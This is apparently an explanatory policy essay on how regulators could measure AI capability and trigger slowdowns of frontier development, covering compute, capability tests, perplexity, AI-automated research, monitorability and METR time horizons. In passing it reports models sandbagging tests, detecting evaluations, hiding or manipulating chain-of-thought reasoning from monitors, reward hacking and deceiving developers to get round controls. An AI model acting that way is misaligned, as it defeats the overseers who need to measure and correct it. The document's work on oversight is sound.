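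A great practical advantage of resilience is that nobody has to time it. It also weakens the case for slowing down. If better defences turned the permanent loss of 200 into a recoverable loss of 20, slowing down would be the better choice only if the probability of that loss were above 20%, instead of 2%. Gans similarly finds that the more people invest in limiting harm, the less they need to learn about it in advance, whether by waiting or by adopting AI faster.

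But resilience takes time to build, and defences against some dangers may never be good enough. Developers can fix some software flaws quickly, but making and distributing a vaccine takes much longer. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument from slow adoption is also weaker for AI that developers use in their own research, because a company can use a new model to help develop its successor without waiting for hospitals or banks to change.

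Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, take a position between restriction and resilience. Their report for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, tests three claims from *Pacing the Frontier*: that full automation of AI research is close, that it would be dangerous, and that an option to slow down is a good response. They find empirical support for rapid progress towards automation, but much thinner evidence on how much faster AI would then improve and how dangerous this would be.

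The Institute for Progress team doesn't think automated research justifies a slowdown today. It wants the government to decide beforehand which kinds of automated research would be too risky and at what threshold. If research crossed a threshold, the government would encourage companies to move computing power and staff from that research to safety work, society's defences or new uses for existing AI. The team thinks AI could still improve much faster under this policy than it does today.

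Until then, Fist and his colleagues recommend measures that cost little or bring other benefits even if automation never becomes dangerous. For example, giving the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year would improve the government's understanding of many AI risks. They also worry that without preparation, a frightened public might demand a crude response, such as a ban on new data centres.

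This is a good answer to the evidence dilemma, as long as the measures have few downsides. That is more doubtful for the team's proposal that the United States extend its lead in AI to gain more time to manage the risks. A reader of the shorter version that Fist and Khan published on Noah Smith's blog objected that this presumably means continuing to accelerate research they might later want to slow. The team would extend the lead partly through export controls and better security, which needn't speed up American research, but a bigger lead helps safety only if companies are willing to slow down and give some of it up.

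Some people think the time for preparation has passed. In August the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argued that it was no longer rational for anyone to work on capabilities at a frontier developer, because if one company stopped, it would be easier for others to stop. Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, but wrote that he was much less confident than he had been two weeks earlier. He thinks most sincere disputes about AI policy stem from different expectations of how fast AI will progress.

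In the same post, Samuel Hammond argues more specifically that the gaps between new models could disappear if AI does all the research. Until now, people have worked slowly enough to leave these gaps, and researchers have used them to examine each model and build better tests. If the gaps disappear, someone would have to create them deliberately. So even a person who wants to wait for evidence has a reason to slow down once automation is far enough along, because otherwise there may be no time to collect it.

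Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues for "building the brakes" so that people can slow AI development if stronger evidence shows they must. If opponents accept that humanity would need a slowdown to survive in some realistic futures, he thinks they are in effect planning to die in those futures. But he warns that international restraint could concentrate power or give authoritarian governments an advantage, and that these harms could sometimes outweigh the benefits even while AI still posed a serious risk.

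Slowing down too early also has risks. Bostrom points out that people may decide an early pause was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help. A pause meant to be brief could also become a permanent ban. In both cases the effects of the slowdown are hard to undo, which by Arrow and Fisher's reasoning is a reason to wait. Their reasoning therefore favours making a slowdown easy to end and repeat, and building the means to carry one out before anybody needs it.

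## Which measurements could trigger a slowdown?

Even a slowdown that is easy to end and repeat needs a trigger. To set one in advance, a regulator has to choose a measurement and a threshold at which the slowdown begins. Ideally, the measurement tracks danger closely, so that the rule catches dangerous models and leaves safe ones alone. The regulator should get the result before the danger arrives, and outsiders should be able to check it. It should also be hard for a developer to stay under the threshold without building a less dangerous model.

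No measurement in use or under discussion does well on all four criteria. The measurements regulators can get early mostly describe what goes into a model, but the harm depends on what the finished model can do.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For most language models, a good estimate is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

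6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, assess and reduce the most serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It may argue that the model does not pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold.

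California's SB 53 covers models starting at 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, including reinforcement learning and later modifications as well as pretraining. Its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new frontier model when they release it, tell the state about serious safety incidents and send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has much the same compute and revenue tests and similar duties. Illinois's SB 315 also combines a compute test with a revenue test.

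None of these laws requires a developer to slow down because a model has crossed the compute threshold. A company can write its reports while training continues. New York came closest in June 2025, when its legislature passed a version that barred developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law left this out. The European Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market, but only because of its risks, not its compute. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to proceed with a model only if they themselves judge its systemic risks acceptable.

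The revenue test is meant to spare small companies from paperwork, not to track danger. A well-funded start-up with no products could train a frontier model and stay below the threshold.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue for using training compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. They point out that capability tends to rise with compute, that a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and that outsiders can check the figure, for instance against records of chips and cloud services. But they think compute is too crude to determine what safeguards a model needs.

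Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, is more critical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that Meta's much smaller Llama 3 8B easily outperformed a year later. By the formula above, Falcon took about five times as much compute to train. Developers can also make a model more capable after training by letting it reason for longer or giving it tools, without adding to its training compute. Hooker would prefer thresholds that are adjusted as the field changes, and an index combining several measures of risk.

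Her objections are much stronger against using compute as a trigger than as a filter. If a filter catches a harmless model, the developer wastes some time on reports, but a mistaken trigger could stop its work for months. Llama 3.1 was trained with nearly four times as much compute as the EU threshold, and anyone has been able to download it for two years without a catastrophe. A fixed threshold also misses more capable models as training becomes more efficient. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take an eighth as much in two years.

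Measuring compute may be more useful for checking a slowdown than for triggering one. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every job they run on their chips so that auditors can see how much compute goes to capability research. They don't think their basic method would withstand determined cheating, but they argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. Such an audit could show that a developer had slowed down, but it couldn't show whether a slowdown was needed.

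### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Dangerous-capability tests are a much more direct measure of what regulators care about. A tester might ask a model expert questions about viruses or have it try to break into a practice network. In a more expensive test, volunteers attempt a laboratory task with the model's help, and the tester compares their results with those of a group that has only the internet.

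Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on compute. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he would let the government block the training or deployment of a model that passes certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He proposes no values for the thresholds, which a qualified agency would set. Lifland sees more promise in capping the compute that companies use for AI research. With a cap, an agency could at least act without first judging how dangerous each model is.

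The tests come fairly late because they require a trained model. Testing partly trained versions helps, but a model's hacking ability may appear only after reinforcement learning. By then its developer has paid for the pretraining and has a strong reason to finish.

Testers also find only the abilities they look for. Pachocki has admitted that OpenAI may not be testing for the new capabilities he expects from its next models, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. A law that set triggers only for hacking and biology would not cover a danger that nobody had thought of.

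An outsider can repeat a test if the developer provides access, and the UK AI Security Institute already tests unreleased models. But a low score is only reassuring if the model performed as well as it could. A developer could deliberately train a model to underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, or the model might underperform without anyone intending it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that auditors could detect this by briefly training the model on the tested tasks. A model with a hidden ability should recover it quickly, while one that lacks the ability should improve slowly. The proposal would also have automated auditors search the company's research for signs that it trained the model to sandbag.

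This is a good check on a dishonest developer, but it may not keep working on models that can detect when they are being tested, as Astra did about half the time. Pachocki expects models to get better at detecting tests and current methods of auditing alignment to become less effective.

### Combined indices

A regulator could avoid having to guess which ability will be dangerous by measuring general capability instead. The research group Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one number. Epoch assumes that each model has a single level of ability *C*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*. It then looks for the values that best fit the known results, using the formula

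expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.1. A model with an index of 130 should score about 27% on it, a model at 150 about 73%, and a model at 170 about 95%. The benchmark hardly distinguishes between models that score near the top, but Epoch can add harder benchmarks without starting a new scale. It can therefore compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. Epoch set the scale so that GPT-5 has an index of 150.

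AI Futures Project proposes that the government use something like this index to adjust how strict a slowdown is. It also suggests limiting developers to models below a certain index value in their research. It recommends that the index give more weight to risky abilities, such as automating AI research, and include private benchmarks, because developers can train on public ones.

That last suggestion matters because a model that is mediocre at most things but superb at hacking could stay below a general-capability threshold. But the more a regulator weights the index towards known dangers, the more the index will miss the same dangers as the dangerous-capability tests. Outsiders can calculate the index for released models without anyone's permission, but they need the developer's cooperation or a law to calculate it for internal models, which matter more for a slowdown.

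### Perplexity

OpenAI's proposed measurement, perplexity, applies earlier, during pretraining. To calculate it, a tester runs the model on a text that it has not seen before. For each token, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the score depends on the probability it gave to the one that really came next. For a text of *N* tokens,

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*(1) + ln *p*(2) + … + ln *p*(*N*)) / *N*

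where *p*(1) is the probability the model gave to the actual first token, and so on. Perplexity itself is e raised to this power. Researchers also call log-perplexity the cross-entropy loss, or simply the loss.

If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, the negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22. Their average, 0.77, is the log-perplexity. The perplexity is e^0.77, or about 2.15, so the model's average uncertainty was about that of a choice between slightly more than two equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of 0.

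OpenAI's published scores for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and GPT-4 are surprisingly close, at about 0.99 and 0.91. Assuming natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token (the geometric mean) rose from 37% to 40%. The results were more dramatic at about 0.76, or 47%. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for over a year, and that after it upgraded to a model at this level, answers to long-standing questions began arriving one after another in a single Slack thread.

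Pachocki argues for using perplexity because he thinks pretraining produces most of a model's intelligence. A model that predicts text well can also compress it well, because predictable text can be stored in very little space. He thinks the other techniques mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a huge amount of data. If he is right, a developer could watch perplexity fall during pretraining and stop before reinforcement learning turned the model's knowledge into dangerous skills. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* also quotes him as saying that the measure works "regardless of the degree of automation of the development process".

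Perplexity also has an advantage over compute because it measures the result of pretraining rather than an input. A more efficient training method lowers perplexity even if compute stays the same. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) reproduces a comment making this point from a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus and was writing in a personal capacity. Much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from such efficiency gains, which a compute threshold would miss.

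Pachocki concedes that scores are hard to compare across laboratories, because developers test on different data and train on different mixtures. They also split text into tokens differently, which can change the score without any change in ability. The model in the example gave the whole three-token text a probability of 10%. If another developer's model split the same text into four tokens and also gave it a probability of 10%, its log-perplexity would be 0.58 instead of 0.77. Under a limit of 0.6, one company would have to stop and the other wouldn't, although their models predicted the text equally well. Microsoft's AI chief has also objected that laboratories' scores aren't directly comparable, according to PYMNTS.

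This problem looks fixable. A regulator could measure per character instead of per token, keep a secret collection of recently written text, and run every developer's model on it. OpenAI's present figures fall well short of this standard because they come from a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, which outsiders can't use to check them, as Diario TI points out.

Choosing the limit is harder. No model can reach 0, because some of any text is unpredictable, and Pachocki admits that nobody knows how low the score can go. If the floor is 0.60, GPT-4's score was 0.31 above it, and the drop to 0.76 roughly halved that distance. A further drop to 0.68 would halve it again. But if the floor is 0.30, that second drop would remove only about a sixth of the remaining distance, so the same 0.08 could be a huge advance or a modest one. Pachocki expects small gains near the floor to bring larger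 leaps in intelligence, so a regulator who lowered the limit in equal steps could allow bigger and bigger jumps in capability.

Perplexity's most serious admitted weakness is that it ignores progress outside pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity. thezvi notes that OpenAI's perplexity scores barely changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, because nearly all the progress came from reasoning and from training after pretraining. A limit set in 2023 slightly below GPT-4's score would have let OpenAI build almost everything it released until late 2025, except the unusually large GPT-4.5.

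*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much a limit on perplexity would slow progress today. Ivanov took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and predicted each model's score on Epoch's index from its release date and the perplexity of its underlying pretrained model. Among models with equal perplexity, the index still rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall (plausible range 35% to 75%).

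If the same holds at the frontier, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov warns that it may not hold, especially if developers respond to the limit by putting all their effort into later training. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that recent models score better on OpenAI's graph partly because developers now train them on more code, which is also what OpenAI tests them on. Ivanov's data weaken this objection, because his main result for the open models was about the same whether he measured perplexity on code, web pages or other text.

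Developers might also find ways to worsen a model's perplexity without making the model much less capable. In Ivanov's example, a model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero has infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. An inspector would notice this, but a developer could spoil its model's predictions more subtly. Checks designed to catch companies that exaggerate their results would miss such manipulation, because a dishonest developer would want a bad score.

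Anthropic's response has been friendly but cautious. On 30 November, thezvi complained that the company preferred capability tests but had named no concrete alternative to perplexity, and urged it to publish its own scores. Four days later, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presented Anthropic's loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but thinks a complete system for pacing AI would have to make up for the drawbacks of basing a limit on it. OpenAI doesn't propose to rely on loss alone either. Perplexity is probably best used to decide when to retest a model, because a large drop suggests that the model may have abilities nobody has tested for.

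### AI that does AI research

Two models with the same perplexity could pose very different risks if one answered customers' emails and the other designed its company's next model. A regulator worried mainly about recursive self-improvement could measure the share of a company's research that AI already does.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) defines two thresholds that could trigger a slowdown, based on a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries. One is met when AI "automates most internal research and engineering", which means that a company would lose more productivity by giving up AI agents in its software research than by laying off half of its engineers and researchers. Suppose a company produces 100 units of research a month. It has crossed this threshold if its output would fall to 40 without AI agents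 but only to 70 without half of its engineers and researchers. A company could cross the threshold while people still make every important decision.

The definition is concrete, but no company will lay off half of its researchers to test itself against it. In September, OpenAI unintentionally ran part of the other half of the test, removing the AI agents, when it suspended internal use of its frontier models for 11 days. But it stopped training at the same time, so even its own managers would struggle to tell how much of the lost output was due to the missing agents. In practice, Clymer and colleagues suggest watching several indicators, such as how much code AI agents write on their own, whether they can do work that takes a person weeks, and how helpful the company's staff find them.

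The other threshold concerns how fast AI could become catastrophically dangerous. A company crosses it when AI agents could quickly (within a year, for example) become able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. The agents would have to get there with less than 100 times the compute that frontier developers use for training, and with help from no more than a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. Clymer and colleagues think this may never happen. Nobody could safely check by letting the agents try, so a regulator would have to estimate from weaker evidence whether the threshold had been crossed.

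Clymer and colleagues call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action" and use them as deadlines for safeguards. For example, developers should be able to detect agents that misuse the company's computers before AI does most of the research, and to protect their software from well-funded hackers before AI can improve dangerously fast. A regulator could turn these deadlines into triggers by requiring a company to stop if it reached a threshold without the safeguards. The regulator would need to start early, since most of the safeguards take more than two years to prepare.

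AI Futures Project assumes in its modelling that its limits on research compute begin at a milestone it calls Automated Coder, when AI fully automates software engineering. This should come before AI automates research, which also requires choosing which experiments to run. But full automation is hard to check. AI's 80% share of Anthropic's code doesn't show how close the company is to the milestone, since the remaining work may be the hardest.

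OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already includes a trigger of this kind. Under the April 2025 version, a model counts as High for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, and as Critical if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of full automation would be achieving a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. If a model reached Critical, OpenAI would have to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Diario TI reports that OpenAI has since classed GPT-6.2 Astra as High.

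A fivefold speed-up is one of the few thresholds stated as a number, but waiting to see whether it lasts could be very risky, because in three months at that speed the company would make as much progress as it used to make in 15. The framework also allows for an earlier sign, an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists, though someone has to judge whether an agent fits that description.

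Anthropic reported in September that, by its own index, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company would have crossed a regulatory trigger of 10% within those six months. However, Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and another company could define "led" differently and report half as much for the same research.

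OpenAI's figures from the same month show that more than half of the tasks its agents completed successfully in four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention, and that high-level planning was a minimal share of the work researchers handed over, according to Fortune. The rate of human intervention would be a natural trigger because it falls towards zero as people drop out of the process, but it also falls if people get careless and stop checking. A company could also stay on the right side of a threshold by having an employee approve each step without reading it. Clymer and colleagues note that nobody has yet worked out what counts as meaningful human approval.

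These measures are still the most relevant for anyone who fears that warning time will shrink, because they measure what would cause that. Someone inside the company has to check them, ideally using a shared definition of what counts as research.

### Incidents, loss of monitorability and estimates of risk

An incident is much harder to dismiss than a rise in an index, which is partly why incidents set off most of the slowdowns of 2026. California's SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" mostly in terms of deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has come about. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack probably would not have met this definition, so a trigger meant to catch unauthorised access to outside systems would need a broader one. SB 53 also only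 requires a company to report a critical safety incident. Outsiders can confirm an incident if there is a victim to complain, but they may never hear of one that stays inside the company.

OpenAI wants the first of its proposed limits to depend mainly on monitorability, or how well developers can monitor a model. Measuring this would catch a problem before an incident. Developers now monitor a model largely by reading its written reasoning, or chain of thought. If they punished the model in training for writing down bad intentions, it might keep the intentions but stop writing them down, so they try not to train on the reasoning itself. OpenAI says it hid the reasoning of o1-preview, its early reasoning model, from users mainly to protect that reasoning from this pressure, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

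Pachocki thinks this approach is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages that the company does have to supervise, they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. He expects the pace of AI progress to depend increasingly on developers' confidence in their monitoring, more than on capability itself.

One way to measure monitorability would be to plant known misbehaviour among a model's normal work and count how much of it the monitors catch. A regulator might require a developer to stop if the share fell below, for example, 95%. Such a rule wouldn't require anyone to predict which capability will be dangerous. Whether a developer could continue would depend on how well people can follow what its model is doing, however capable the model is. But planted misbehaviour may be easier to spot than the real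 kind, and a developer could tune its monitors to the planted examples. A high score also wouldn't show that people could stop a problem in time.

The simplest approach in principle would be to estimate the risk itself instead of relying on these indirect measures. AI Futures Project originally considered this its best guess at an ideal system. Several outside assessors with the same access as an employee would each estimate the chance that a company's work over a given period would lead to catastrophe, and the government would compare a weighted average of their estimates with a limit, such as 1% a month. This would reward a company for making its models safer as well as for slowing down. For example, a company that switched to a less efficient but more transparent design would lower its estimated risk, though it might get no credit under a capability index.

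The risk estimates would be largely opinion. The US aviation regulator allows a catastrophic failure condition at most once in a billion flight hours, but engineers can draw on decades of data about how aircraft parts fail. Suppose three assessors put the monthly risk from an AI company at 0.2%, 1% and 6%. The average is 2.4%, so the company has to stop. Without the highest estimate, the average is 0.6% and the company can carry on. Whoever chose the assessors would in effect have decided the result, and AI Futures Project expects companies to put pressure on the process.

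The group has become more sceptical of this approach for now. By December, Lifland was arguing against basing the pace on safety cases and wrote that the state of risk assessment made contested judgement calls unavoidable. He still wanted the government to have the power to block dangerous training, because he trusted the companies' judgement even less.

It would make sense for a regulator to use the measurements in sequence instead of choosing one. Planned compute could determine which developers the regulator examines. A drop in perplexity or a jump in the share of research done by AI could prompt another round of testing. Dangerous capabilities or a failure of monitoring could then trigger a halt, as could incidents that reveal something the testers missed. A false alarm in the early stages would lead to a few weeks of testing instead of a halt. The table rates each measurement as it stood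 in late 2026.

| Measurement | Tracks danger? | Known before the danger? | Can outsiders check it? | Hard to game? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Loosely, and less each year | Yes, before training | Yes, from chip and cloud records | Fairly, but efficient methods get round it |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Closely, for dangers on the list | Usually, once a model exists | Yes, with access | Moderately; models may underperform |
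| Capability index | Loosely | Usually, once a model exists | Yes for released models | Moderately, with private benchmarks |
| Perplexity | Loosely; misses later training | Yes, during pretraining | Not yet; needs a shared text | Unclear |
| AI's share of AI research | Closely, for self-improvement | Probably | Only from inside the company | No; definitions are flexible |
| Incidents | Very closely | No | If there is an outside victim | No; companies can avoid looking |
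| Loss of monitorability | Closely, for loss of control | Probably | With access, but methods are new | Unclear |
| Direct estimates of risk | Closely, if the assessors are right | Yes, in principle | Only by making another estimate | No; depends on who assesses |

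## How far ahead can a dangerous level of capability be seen?

Regulators can get advance warning of a danger from some of these measurements, but a government that needs six months to act can do little with two weeks' notice. To estimate how much notice it will have, a regulator has to know how capable models are now, how fast they are improving and at what level of capability danger begins. The best-known attempt to measure the first two is by METR, a research nonprofit that estimates models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes to do it, that the model completes at a stated success rate.

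### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt tasks that a computer can mark, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person needs two hours and another needs eight, it counts as a four-hour task. For some tasks METR has no reliable human times and uses experts' estimates. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts how often the model succeeds at tasks of length *t*:

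probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *k* sets how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 16 hours and *k* is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of four-hour tasks, 50% of 16-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks.

The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, not by how long the model works on it. AI agents usually finish several times faster. The human times are for people who are new to a project, and someone who already knows the code might need far less time.

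Marcus, a long-standing sceptic, objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the real problem with these models is reliability. This is a good objection for ordinary work, where somebody has to find and fix the failures, but a weaker one for danger, because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. Still, repeated attempts help less than this suggests. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, five attempts at each task would raise its success rate from 50% to only about 66%.

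### How much warning the trend gives

If the horizon doubles every *d* days, a model with a horizon of *h* hours is followed by one that reaches a threshold of *L* hours after

warning time = *d* × log₂(*L*/*h*)

Suppose a law starts a slowdown when a model's time horizon reaches 167 hours, about a working month. In May 2026, METR put the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". Going from 16 hours to 167 takes about 3.4 doublings. METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, which would leave about 300 days of warning. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. With a similar doubling time of 207 days, the warning would be about 700 days.

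The starting point is uncertain too, because METR's interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. The table shows the days of warning for each combination. Its middle column uses four months, the doubling time in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

| Horizon in May 2026 | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every four months | Doubling every 207 days |
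|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 380 | 520 | 890 |
| 16 hours | 300 | 410 | 700 |
| 55 hours | 140 | 200 | 330 |

Counting from 8 May, when METR published the reading, a model would cross the threshold between late September 2026 and October 2028. The earliest date passed two months ago, so the measurement is consistent both with a model having already crossed the threshold and with almost two more years of warning.

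An error in the growth rate usually matters more than an error in the measured horizon. If the true horizon is twice the measured one, the regulator loses one doubling time of warning, but if the true doubling time is half the estimate, the regulator loses half of the warning. Reassuringly, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10% after allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about 107 days of warning at the fast rate. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, which would bring the trigger 32 to 49 days closer.

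But his check covers only one source of error, and he couldn't test whether METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder for AI, so models got from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours. The leading models passed through most of that easy stretch in 2023 and 2024. A doubling time that includes those years may therefore underestimate how long future doublings will take. But if AI is speeding up AI research, the doubling time could shrink. If each doubling took 20% less time than the one before, the 300 days would become about 235.

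### A yardstick that is too short

The 167-hour threshold is also about ten times the longest horizon that METR trusted its test to measure. To put an upper limit on a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR's estimate of 12 hours came with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. By May, the suite, Time Horizon 1.1, had reached the limit of what it could measure, and METR marked any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable. Only 5 of the suite's 31 long tasks had measured human completion times.

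METR later added tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones, in an update on 20 November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) nonetheless warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Longer tests are also expensive. If three people each spent a month on each of 30 tasks, measuring how long people take would alone require seven and a half years of skilled work.

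The update found continued exponential growth on tasks that a computer can mark, but weaker results on work that takes judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Even on such work, results had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year, with the newest models.

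The gap between tests and real work is large. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating METR's chart gives figures 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

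OpenAI's figures look less reassuring at lower success rates. In March, its agents completed an estimated 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). By October they completed 46% of those, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, so they did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. This growth doesn't look slow, though part of it could come from researchers giving the agents different kinds of work.

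If the 50% horizon for real research at OpenAI was about three hours in October, a working month would be 5.8 doublings away, which would take more than 500 days even at the fast rate. Naam's criticism is a good reason to expect more time before AI can do a month of real research, but not to expect a long wait.

### One model, several readings

Someone also has to decide what counts as a success. METR's reviewers look for reward hacks, in which a model gets a good score without doing the task as intended, and change the scores where necessary. METR's reading for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs. With a trigger at 167 hours and a doubling time of 89 days, those readings would have given a regulator nearly a year, less than four months or no time to act.

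A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that gives it tools and manages its memory. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation, using its standard harness, scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's context. A trigger set at 80% would have started a slowdown only with the second harness.

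The standard harness is fairer for comparing companies, but the higher score matters more for judging danger, because anyone who wants a model's full abilities will choose the software that brings them out. A trigger has to specify the scoring rule and the harness as well as the threshold score, or a developer can choose whichever result suits it. Models can also sometimes recognise a test and behave differently.

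### Why most alarms could be false

Even a good test produces many false alarms when dangerous models are rare. Suppose 5% of new models are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous, and the test flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 safe ones. Only 45 of the 140 flags, about one in three, are correct.

With a dozen frontier models a year, such a test would raise a flag about every seven months. If the first two flags were false, companies would press the regulator to ignore the third, although it would be just as likely to be correct as the first.

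The same test's flags become more reliable as dangerous models become more common. If half of new models were dangerous, 90% of its flags would be correct. While dangerous models are still rare, a regulator could give the flagged models a second test. If that test had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, 81% of the models that failed both would be dangerous. But the two tests together would miss almost one dangerous model in five, instead of one in ten. Real tests probably make some of the same mistakes, so a second one would help less than this.

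A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows the real error rates. A hospital can check a cancer test on thousands of patients whose diagnosis later becomes clear, but no regulator has a large collection of frontier models known to be dangerous.

### How wide a safety margin has to be

A regulator can allow for delays by setting the trigger below the level it fears. The distance between the two is the safety margin. Capability keeps growing while the regulator waits for the next test, while testers produce a result and while the developer responds. If these take *i*, *m* and *r* days, the trigger should be no higher than

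trigger = feared level / 2^((*i* + *m* + *r*)/*d*)

Suppose 167 hours is now the feared level instead of the trigger. If the regulator tests every 90 days, each test takes two weeks and a slowdown takes 60 days to begin, up to 164 days can pass between a model reaching the trigger and the slowdown starting. Two weeks is realistic, since METR says an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. For the slowdown to start by the time horizons reach 167 hours, the trigger has to be about 47 hours if horizons double every 89 days, or 96 hours if they double every 207 days. Testing every month instead of every quarter would raise the 47-hour trigger to 74 hours, so more frequent testing lets development go further before the slowdown starts.

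These margins assume that the readings are accurate. If a reading could be too low by a factor of 2.3, the 47-hour trigger should be lowered to about 20 hours. A government that still had to pass a law would need a much wider margin. If that took nine months and the other delays stayed the same, the trigger would have to be about six hours, which is half of METR's estimate for a model that Anthropic released in February.

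Capability doesn't grow as smoothly as the formula assumes. The longest measured time horizon rose from about five hours to about 12 in the two and a half months between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, although the second figure is very uncertain. Either the margin has to cover a jump like that, or testers have to check the model during training. Testers also need access to internal models. METR's regular chart covers only public models, and Anthropic had three internal ones that were better than any the public had seen, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

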